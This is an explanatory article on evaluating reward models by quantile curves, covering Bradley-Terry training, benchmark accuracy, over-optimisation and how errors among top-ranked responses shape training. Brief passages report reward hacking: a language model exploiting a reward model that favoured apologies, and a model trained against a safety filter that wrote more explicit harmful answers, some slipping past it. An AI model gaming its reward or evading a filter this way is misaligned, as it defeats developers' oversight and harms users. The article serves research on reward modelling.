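# Quantile curves for evaluating reward models: how accuracy varies with response quality

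## What a single accuracy score measures and what it hides

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Companies that train language models use these numbers in place of human ratings because training needs far more ratings than people could give. Researchers usually summarize a reward model's performance by its average accuracy on pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled. A quantile curve instead plots performance against response quality, from the worst responses to the best. No standard protocol exists under this name, but several research groups have measured parts of such curves, each with its own setup.

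### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and one added layer reduces that list to a single score. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model has no added layer and derives its score from the probability that the language model assigns to the response.

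The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The marks can come from people, from a check against a known answer, or from another language model acting as judge. They record which response won, but not by how much. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, points out that training on such marks can penalise a good response that narrowly lost in the same way as a very bad one.

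To turn wins and losses into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a probability of about 0.73. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the response the annotator chose. Here the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. Once the gap has grown to 3 in the right direction, the loss is only 0.05, so a pair that the model already separates well has little further effect on training.

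The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 0.73, so a score means nothing on its own. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states the formula's assumptions: every response has a fixed true value for its prompt, annotators add personal biases to that value, and the differences between those biases follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve.

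### What the scores are for

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler of the two main uses of a reward model, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The language model produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

In reinforcement learning, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective, as Dorka writes it, is the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the one that training started from. The penalty limits over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality by a more trusted measure stalls or falls. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so training can do without a learned reward model. Wang,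 He and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Reward Models* that general-purpose alignment has no such check and still depends on learned reward models.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used for best-of-n or reinforcement learning needs only to put responses in the right order. This is clearly true for best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring response regardless of how high its score is. It is less clear for reinforcement learning, because many of its algorithms use the gap between a response's score and the average score of its batch, as Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Discretizing Reward Models*. Accuracy measures only the ordering, so two reward models with identical orderings have the same accuracy but can train a language model differently.

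### Pairwise accuracy and the benchmarks that report it

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success. A model that scores at random gets 50 percent. *RewardBench*, an early and widely used benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the reward model a chosen and a rejected completion for each prompt and counts a win when the chosen one scores higher. Researchers still report pairwise accuracy, for instance in *RightDiff* (2026).

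When annotators often disagree, a reward model's accuracy against their labels reflects both the model's errors and the annotators' disagreements. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63 percent between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human preferences.

The successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), avoids part of this problem by using responses that are right or wrong on stated grounds. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct one highest, so random scoring yields 25 percent. The sixth domain, Ties, consists of questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the Ties score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends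 on whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the wrong responses | Leading model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | False statements | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Break a stated constraint | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Wrong answer | 77.6 |
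| Safety | 450 | Comply or refuse wrongly | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Off topic or unresponsive | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer where several are right | 81.2 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks first on the list that Malik and colleagues published, averages 84.1 across six domains, but its scores in single domains range from 66.3 to 98.4. The domains count equally whatever their size, so one Ties prompt affects the average almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

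The scoring rule matters as much as the data. A reward model that ranks the correct response above only two of the three wrong ones fails the prompt under the four-way rule but earns two thirds of the credit under pairwise scoring. *RMGAP* (2026) notes that one ranking error is enough to lose an item under best-of-n accuracy in general. If a model were right in 90 percent of single comparisons and its errors were independent (real errors seldom are), it would pass about 73 percent of four-way items, so both numbers would describe the same ability. Published results use different rules. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-way item into three pairs, while *VERA* (2026) scores the Ties questions by simple selection and warns that neither its Ties results nor averages that include them match the published ones.

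The average is still useful. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling on seven other tests and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark average and the average result, although the benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results much less accurately. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the distance between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the language model it produces the "proxy gap".

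### Comparisons that the average runs together

Two reward models with similar average accuracy can fail on different kinds of items. RM-Bench, another benchmark, varies the style of its responses, and in its hard variant the worse response looks more polished than the better one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces RM-Bench results in which Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 averages 67.6 percent and Nemotron-340B-Reward averages 69.5 percent. The Skywork model leads on easy items, 88.9 percent to 81.0, but drops to 42.1 percent on hard items, below the 50 percent expected from chance, while Nemotron scores 56.1. Anyone comparing only the averages would see a two-point difference and miss the fourteen-point difference on hard items.

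Comparisons can be sorted by quality as well as style, but standard benchmarks provide much less information about quality. In five of the six RewardBench 2 domains, every test item compares one correct response with flawed ones. A reward model can do very well in those domains without ever ranking two good responses, even though a strong language model produces good responses most of the time.

The Ties domain does compare good responses with each other, but only to check that the reward model scores them alike. Viswanathan and colleagues think this check deserves far more weight. They split accuracy into discriminative ability, the chance that the better of two unequal responses scores higher, and specificity, the chance that two equally good responses score the same, ignoring small gaps in both cases. In one of their examples, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. A Skywork reward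 model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, though both won titles that year, and it scored Jack Sock, who won none, at −18.8. With gaps below 3 ignored, its discriminative ability on this prompt was 83.3 percent and its specificity 25 percent. Ordinary accuracy, computed on pairs in which one response is always better, measures only discriminative ability. It doesn't measure how a model handles ties, which are likely to be common among good answers to simple questions.

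### Quantiles, bands and the two curves

To sort comparisons by quality, an evaluator needs a measure of quality to treat as correct. This reference quality may come from human ratings, verified correctness, or a stronger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement. The evaluator uses it to rank a population of responses. A response's quantile is its position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so in a population of 1,000, the response that ranks above 900 others has a quantile of about 0.9. A quality band is a range of quantiles, such as 0.8 to 1 for the top fifth.

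A band accuracy curve plots pairwise accuracy against the quality band that both responses come from. A selection curve shows how the reference quality of the responses a reward model selects changes with how selective it is, measured for example by n in best-of-n sampling. Both curves are ways to evaluate a reward model, whereas Dorka's Quantile Reward Model is itself a reward model that outputs quantiles of a distribution of possible rewards for a single response.

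A small calculation shows how much an average can leave out. Divide a large population into five equal bands and draw two responses at random. Each has a one-in-five chance of landing in the top fifth, so both do so in 1/5 × 1/5 = 4 percent of draws. Now imagine a reward model that orders every pair correctly except when both responses are in the top fifth, where it orders them at random. It gets half of that 4 percent right and everything else:

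$$0.96 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.98$$

Suppose a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, except that it guesses at random when both are in the top fifth by quality. Only 4 percent of randomly drawn pairs are of this kind, so its pairwise accuracy is 98 percent. The band accuracy curve shows 100 percent in the lower four bands and 50 percent in the top band. If the model ranked the top fifth exactly backwards, its pairwise accuracy would still be 96 percent.

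Failures in narrower bands are even easier to miss. The share of random pairs that fall inside the top fraction q is q², so guessing on those pairs instead of ranking them correctly lowers overall accuracy by q²/2. That is half a percentage point for the top tenth and five thousandths of a point for the top hundredth, which is too small for a benchmark of ordinary size to detect. With five bands, 80 percent of random pairs join responses from two different bands, and these tend to be the easy comparisons. A reward model that ranked all of those pairs correctly but guessed within every band would reach 90 percent accuracy.

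The location of the errors also affects selection. A second imaginary model, which guesses when both responses are in the bottom fifth and is otherwise perfect, has the same 98 percent pairwise accuracy as the one above. The table gives the average quantile of the response that each model would select from n random samples.

| Samples (n) | Guesses in the bottom fifth | Guesses in the top fifth |
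|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

To two decimal places, the left-hand results match those of a flawless reward model, because a set of four or more samples almost never falls entirely in the bottom fifth. The right-hand column levels off at 0.90. A set of 16 samples usually includes several from the top fifth, and the model picks one of those at random, which gives an average of 0.90 however many samples are drawn. The selection curve flattens because the reward model can't rank responses within the top fifth, and the 98 percent accuracy that both models share doesn't show that the curve flattens or where.

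Real reward models fail in less clear-cut ways, but measurements have found similar unevenness. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a study of rewards based on written grading criteria, reports 40.3 percent agreement with a trusted judge on pairs of high-reward responses and 66.2 percent on pairs of low-reward ones.

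## Why errors among the best responses matter most in training

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both shift a language model's output towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Errors in scoring those responses therefore do more damage than errors in scoring responses that the language model now rarely produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can be accurate on average over labelled comparisons and still fail, because optimisation can concentrate on the responses whose scores are much too high.

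### Over-optimisation in the gold-model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this failure, which researchers had often seen but seldom quantified. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters because human ratings would have cost too much, and treated the response it scored higher in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

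They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This is the average, over the optimised model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely optimisation made each response. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

As the divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score's gain under best-of-n fitted a simple curve:

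$$\text{gain} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, as further selection undoes the earlier improvement. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the proxies did little better than guessing.

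Simple random error can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. The expected gold score then rises by half a point for every point of proxy score, however high the proxy score is. Half the apparent gain is noise, but more selection never lowers the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall comes mainly from errors on responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a cruder case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model persistently exploited this pattern, and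 training collapsed.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40 percent between 600 comparisons and 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted their smallest proxy almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but extra labels bring sharply diminishing returns under both. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites similar declines under direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

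A gold model is still a reward model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

### How training weights each quantile

The gold-model curves show that quality eventually falls, but they don't show which errors are responsible. *Chasing the Tail* addresses this with a theorem about the standard training objective, in which the penalty for moving away from the starting model is β times the KL divergence. A smaller β therefore means harder optimisation. The objective has a known solution:

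$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained model. The probability of each response under π is its probability under π₀ multiplied by an exponential of its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that a response's true reward r* fully determines its proxy reward through some function f, so that r = f(r*). The second is that both rewards have an even spread between 0 and 1 across the starting model's responses. Each reward is then also a quantile, and f can put responses in the wrong order but can't bunch their scores together. Running f backwards, f⁻¹(u) is the true quantile of the response that the proxy places at quantile u. The theorem gives the trained model's win rate, which is the chance that one of its responses is truly better than a random response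 from the starting model:

$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) \propto e^{u/\beta}$$

The weights w(u) add up to one, so this is a weighted average of true quantiles. The weights grow steeply towards the proxy's top scores. At β = 0.1, the highest-scoring response gets 148 times the weight of the median one. At this setting, about 63 percent of the trained model's responses come from the proxy's top tenth, and less than 1 percent come from its bottom half.

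The KL divergence depends only on β, because every f that the theorem allows produces the same even spread of scores. Two reward models with the same β therefore move the language model equally far, and any difference in win rate comes from how they order the responses.

### Equal accuracy, unequal results

Consider two imaginary reward models. One ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order within the top half, so that the best response of all gets the score that belongs to the median. The other reverses the order within the bottom half. Two random responses both land in a given half a quarter of the time, so each model gets a quarter of pairs wrong and has a pairwise accuracy of 75 percent. The formula gives these win rates:

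| β | KL divergence | Perfect ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Under very light optimisation, the two faulty models are almost equally useful. By β = 0.1, the model with the reversed bottom half reaches 0.90, the same as a perfect model to two decimal places, while the other reaches 0.60. The last column also rises and then falls, as the gold score did in the experiments. Light training helps because it moves the language model out of the bottom half, which that column's reward model correctly ranks below the top half. Harder training then pushes the language model towards the responses that the reward model scores highest, which are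 actually of average quality.

Best-of-n sampling with nine samples produces a KL divergence of 1.31, and the two faulty models again reach win rates of 0.90 and 0.60. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) explains that the results are similar because best-of-n also applies an exponential weight, but to the logarithm of a response's rank instead of its raw score.

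Even a far less accurate model can do better in training. A model that ranks the top tenth of responses correctly, places them above everything else, and reverses the remaining 90 percent gets only 19 percent of pairs right. It does harm at β = 1, where its win rate is 0.47, but its win rate rises to 0.64 at β = 0.1 and 0.97 at β = 0.02, well ahead of the model that reverses the top half and gets 75 percent of pairs right. *Chasing the Tail* concludes from calculations like these that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training, and the paper's own training experiments, which use rubric-based rewards, are consistent with that.

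More generally, a lemma in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that a limit on pairwise errors implies a limit on how much those errors can change win rates. But accuracy measured on the starting model's responses is still a weak guarantee after heavy training. At β = 0.1, the top-scoring response becomes ten times as likely as before training, so an error there counts ten times as heavily as in the accuracy figure.

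### How far the theorem can be trusted

The damage depends on how large a share of the top responses the reward model misranks. As β approaches zero, the trained model produces only the response with the highest proxy score. If the reward model reverses the order of the top share c of responses, that response has a true quantile of 1 − c, so the win rate falls to 1 − c. Reversing the top half leaves a win rate of 0.50, no better than the starting model. Reversing the top tenth leaves 0.90, which most developers would consider a success. By win rate, then, reversing only a small top share can't make the trained model worse than the starting model. But win rate reflects only how responses rank. If the best response is a correct proof and the response at quantile 0.9 is a near miss, the loss in quality is much larger than the 0.1 drop in win rate suggests.

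In the formula, "top" also means top by proxy score, so the top responses can include bad ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model produces each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the third 2 percent. The reward model ranks the first two correctly but scores the third above both because of a spurious feature. It correctly orders about 92 percent of pairs of different responses sampled from the starting model, yet strong optimisation would select the worst response.

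The same thing can happen in the theorem's setting. Suppose a reward model ranks the worst 2 percent of responses above all the others and makes no other mistake. Its pairwise accuracy is 96 percent. The win rate is 0.74 at β = 0.1 but only 0.37 at β = 0.02, so hard training leaves the language model worse than it started. A band accuracy curve with five bands of true quality would show 82 percent in the bottom band and 100 percent in the other four. Anyone who read only the upper bands would approve this reward model. The selection curve would show the problem, because it is based on the responses that the reward model picks.

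Real reward models also violate the assumption that true reward determines proxy reward. In the Wimbledon example above, two equally correct answers received scores 18 points apart, which no function of true quality could produce. The formula still holds if f⁻¹(u) is redefined as the average true quantile of all the responses at proxy quantile u. Random errors then make the win rate level off as β shrinks, rather than fall. For example, a model that orders the top half at random has a win rate of 0.75 at β = 0.1 and stays there as β shrinks, because the responses at each proxy quantile in the top half have an average true quantile of 0.75.

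The even spread of scores depends partly on the choice of scale. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) obtains it by replacing each proxy score with its quantile. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this works exactly only when no two responses tie. A reward such as the share of test cases that a program passes takes only a few values, so responses often tie and the formula is approximate. Ordinary training uses the raw scores instead of quantiles, and their spread differs from one reward model to another.

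### Training speed and the spread of scores

Dividing every score by ten has the same effect in the training formula as multiplying β by ten. At β = 0.1, it lowers the win rate achieved with a perfect ranking from 0.90 to 0.58, although the ranking's accuracy is still 100 percent in every band. Developers can correct this by putting all reward models on a common scale, but that doesn't help when a reward model gives widely different scores to unusual responses and nearly equal scores to those the language model normally produces.

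*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem through reward variance, the variance of the scores across a language model's own responses to a prompt. When the variance is low, the usual training algorithms get almost no signal about how to change the model. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. It also proves that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the language model quickly and others arbitrarily slowly.

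Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a gold reward model as the standard. Five proxies correctly ordered between 59 and 66 percent of pairs of the language model's own responses. For a sixth reward model, the researchers squeezed the gold model's scores together without changing their order. This model was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five proxies, and it raised the gold score more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, and so few reward models are not enough to establish the general relationship.

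Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. In longer runs with the proxies, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted the early gains better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. The best reward model also differed between language models, because variance depends on the responses each one tends to give. None of this affects best-of-n sampling, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

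*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines individual errors during training. Training usually makes a response less likely if it scores below the language model's current average, so a wrong score in that range seldom matters. This agrees with the theorem's low weight on the worst responses. Mediocre responses cause more trouble. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre response started out much more likely than the best one, training made it even more likely and stalled. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 let training go straight to the best one.

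A test on a real language model produced a similar pattern. Shang and colleagues trained the model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at first, giving half the reward for each could leave the model satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. Splitting the reward worked well when the constraints were about equally easy.

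Shang and her co-authors also prove that errors on very improbable responses have a negligible effect. This is consistent with the example of the worst 2 percent because the two results describe different stages of training. The exponential formula gives the final optimum, where a rare response with a high score can dominate. The proof covers a limited period of training, and as that period lengthens, a response must be exponentially rarer for its errors to remain negligible. Training may therefore end before the language model finds the reward model's worst mistakes, whereas a best-of-n search with thousands of samples may well find them.

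These complications help explain why accuracy predicts training results poorly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the trained language model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each in the same reinforcement learning recipe. Those with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce better language models, and the smallest tended to encourage longer answers. Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by forgiving harmless mistakes, those in which every worse response scores below the language model's average. Across four language models and 13 reward models, this version usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

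### Uses that depend on the bottom or the middle

A filter that blocks bad responses must be accurate near its cut-off but doesn't need to make fine distinctions among excellent responses. Suppose it blocks the lowest-scoring tenth. The imaginary model with the reversed bottom half gives its lowest scores to responses with true quantiles between 0.4 and 0.5, so the filter would block average responses and let all the worst ones through. The model with the reversed top half would filter perfectly, so it is the right choice for this job even though it failed in training.

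A developer who instead wants to keep the better half of a dataset could use either model, because both put every response in the correct half despite their 75 percent accuracy. Only errors that move a response across the cut-off change which responses are kept, so for this purpose the evaluator should measure accuracy around the median.

Training a language model to work with a filter makes the region around the cut-off even more important. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded answers to unsafe prompts for being more obviously unsafe, because a filter was expected to catch those more easily. The language model seemed to refuse less often and wrote more explicit harmful responses, some of which the filter still missed.

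Some training methods focus on the worst responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a method that searches for low-reward responses to make them rarer. It either samples responses below a reward threshold or gives each response a weight that grows exponentially as its reward falls. The second option reverses the usual training formula, so a reward model that failed to distinguish terrible responses from mediocre ones would misdirect the search, while mistakes among the best responses would hardly matter.

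## Choosing what the quantiles are taken over

Some applications depend on the best responses, others on the worst or on those near a cut-off. In each case, the evaluator has to choose how to measure quality and which responses to rank. The top tenth by human rating differs from the top tenth by the reward model's score, and both change with the prompts and language models that the responses come from. There is no standard way to make these choices, so two studies that report accuracy "in the top tenth" may have measured it on different kinds of responses.

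### Quality or score

An evaluator can rank responses by their reference quality or by the reward model's own score. The constant-noise model, a version of the earlier example of simple random error, shows how much the two rankings can differ. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds an independent error with the same distribution at every level of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the correlation between score and quality whenever the error is independent:

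$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

Here ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. In the constant-noise model ε is 1, so the correlation is 0.71 and the reward model orders 75 percent of random pairs correctly.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The 99th percentile of a normal distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a response at that percentile has a score of 2.33 × 1.41 = 3.29. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of the response's score. Its expected true quality is therefore 1.645, which is only the 95th percentile of quality.

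About 17 percent of responses with this score are in the top hundredth by true quality, while 30 percent are not even in the top tenth. Their average quantile is 0.91, lower than the 0.95 that corresponds to their average quality, because a response's quantile can fall much further below 0.95 than it can rise above it. The same shrinkage happens when predicting score from quality. A response at the 99th percentile of true quality gets, on average, a score at the 95th percentile. Only 47 percent of the responses in the top tenth by score are also in the top tenth by quality.

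*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* uses the same assumptions to derive how pairwise accuracy relates to the true reward lost in training. In practice, top scores may be even less reliable than these assumptions imply, because constant noise can't produce the fall in quality seen in the gold-model experiments.

Grouping responses by true quality shows at which quality levels the reward model misjudges them, while grouping by score shows how much to trust a high score. For example, the earlier reward model that ranks the worst 2 percent of responses above all others has a low accuracy of 82 percent in the bottom fifth by true quality. When responses are grouped by score, that low accuracy appears in the top fifth, where a tenth of the responses are from that worst 2 percent. A developer who plans to use only high-scoring responses needs the accuracy by score.

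Taking quantiles over the reward model's score also requires fewer reference ratings. The model can score a million responses, and people then need to rate only those in the bands of interest, whereas ranking by quality requires a reference rating for every response. Those ratings also contain errors. If only one annotator rates each response, the top quality band will include some mediocre responses that were rated too generously.

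Comparing several reward models on the score axis requires quantiles or some other common scale. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) plotted the accuracy of Anthropic's preference models above a rising score threshold, after subtracting each model's mean score on a held-out dataset. This aligns the centres of the score distributions but not their spreads. If two models' scores are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 3, a threshold two points above the mean keeps 2 percent of responses for the first model and 25 percent for the second. A threshold at the 0.9 quantile keeps a tenth of the responses for both.

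### Within each prompt or across prompts

A pooled ranking puts the responses to all prompts in one list, while a within-prompt ranking compares each response only with others to the same prompt. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines a response's within-prompt quantile as the probability that a new response from the language model would score lower.

Suppose three responses to prompt A score 6, 4 and 2, and three responses to prompt B score 3, 1 and −1. The top third of the pooled list contains two responses, both to A. Adding 4 to every score for B makes them 7, 5 and 3. The order within each prompt doesn't change, so pairwise accuracy and the best-of-n choice stay the same. But the pooled top third now contains one response to each prompt.

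Bradley-Terry training doesn't prevent such shifts, because its loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. In *Poolwise*, a protocol for evaluating selection across prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that reward scores vary between prompts much more than human ratings do. On HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated responses, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in six reward models' scores but almost none of the variance in the ratings. The same score can also fall at different quantiles in different datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 percent of the responses in half of HelpSteer, an older collection, kept 46 to 60 percent of those in HelpSteer2.

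Pooling responses across prompts can also make a reward model or judge look better than it is at choosing between responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The correlation between its ratings and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses but 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the top-rated response to each prompt achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would bring. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores, so much of the pooled agreement was about which prompts had good responses.

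With a split like that, a pooled top tenth contains almost no responses to most prompts. If prompt averages and the deviations of responses from them were both normally distributed, the pooled top tenth would include 88 percent of the responses to a prompt two standard deviations above average, but only 0.2 percent of the responses to an average prompt. Accuracy in that band would measure the reward model's performance on prompts to which nearly every response is excellent.

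Subtracting each prompt's average score removes differences in average between prompts, but not other differences. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts the points deviated clearly from a straight diagonal, by amounts that varied between prompts. The same gain in score can therefore move a response up many places on one prompt and only a few on another.

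Best-of-n sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, so within-prompt quantiles suit it best. Pooled ranks are appropriate when a developer compares responses to different prompts, as in filtering a dataset. Landesberg adds that pooled measures can be adequate for comparing language models over many prompts.

Within-prompt quantiles discard information about absolute quality. If a language model fails a hard mathematics problem every time, even the top tenth of its answers are wrong. Jacobson and colleagues note that correctness rewards are already comparable across prompts, and that converting them to quantiles changes the goal from average accuracy to performance relative to each prompt.

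To estimate within-prompt quantiles, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* samples M responses to each prompt once, stores their rewards, and compares the reward of every later response with the stored ones. The estimate is always a multiple of 1/M. With 16 stored responses, its standard error is about 0.075 for a response whose true quantile is 0.9, which is too large for narrow bands at the top. With 100, the standard error falls to 0.03.

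Computing quantiles requires a rule for tied rewards. Suppose 12 of the 16 stored responses pass every test and the other four fail. The method in *Controlling Sharpening* counts stored rewards that are equal or lower, so every passing response gets a quantile of 1 and belongs to the top tenth. Counting only lower rewards would give each passing response a quantile of 0.25 and leave the top tenth empty. Ties also occur with rewards that aren't pass-or-fail. The GPT-5 judge in Landesberg's study used only about 20 distinct ratings and tied two thirds of the pairs.

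### Which responses make up the population

A quantile also depends on the other responses in the ranking. The table shows this for a starting model whose responses have normally distributed quality. The mixed population adds an equal number of responses from a better language model, with the same spread in quality and an average one standard deviation higher. The optimised population consists of responses that the constant-noise reward model selected from sets of 16 starting-model responses. The table's values are positions in the starting model's quality ranking.

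| Population | Median response | Start of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Equal mix with a better model | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Best-of-16 from the starting model | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A response at the starting model's 95th percentile is in the top tenth of that model's responses but not in the top tenth of the other two populations. Accuracy in "the top tenth" can therefore mean accuracy on the best 10 percent of a language model's responses or on roughly the best 1 percent.

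For predictions about training, it is natural to take the quantiles over responses sampled from the model that the developer plans to train, because best-of-n and the win-rate formula both weight responses by their rank among that model's outputs. But this requires new samples and new reference ratings for each new language model.

A mixed population can serve many users and covers a wider range of quality, but its top band may contain few responses from the model of interest. In the table's mixed population, the better model wrote 87 percent of the top tenth, so fewer than 2 percent of random pairs from that band compare two responses by the starting model. Distinguishing a strong model's responses from a weak one's may also be easier for the reward model than ranking several responses by one model. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) restricted RewardBench 2 to prompts whose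 four responses came from language models of similar size. It calls this setting particularly challenging, because similarly capable models produce responses with finer differences in quality.

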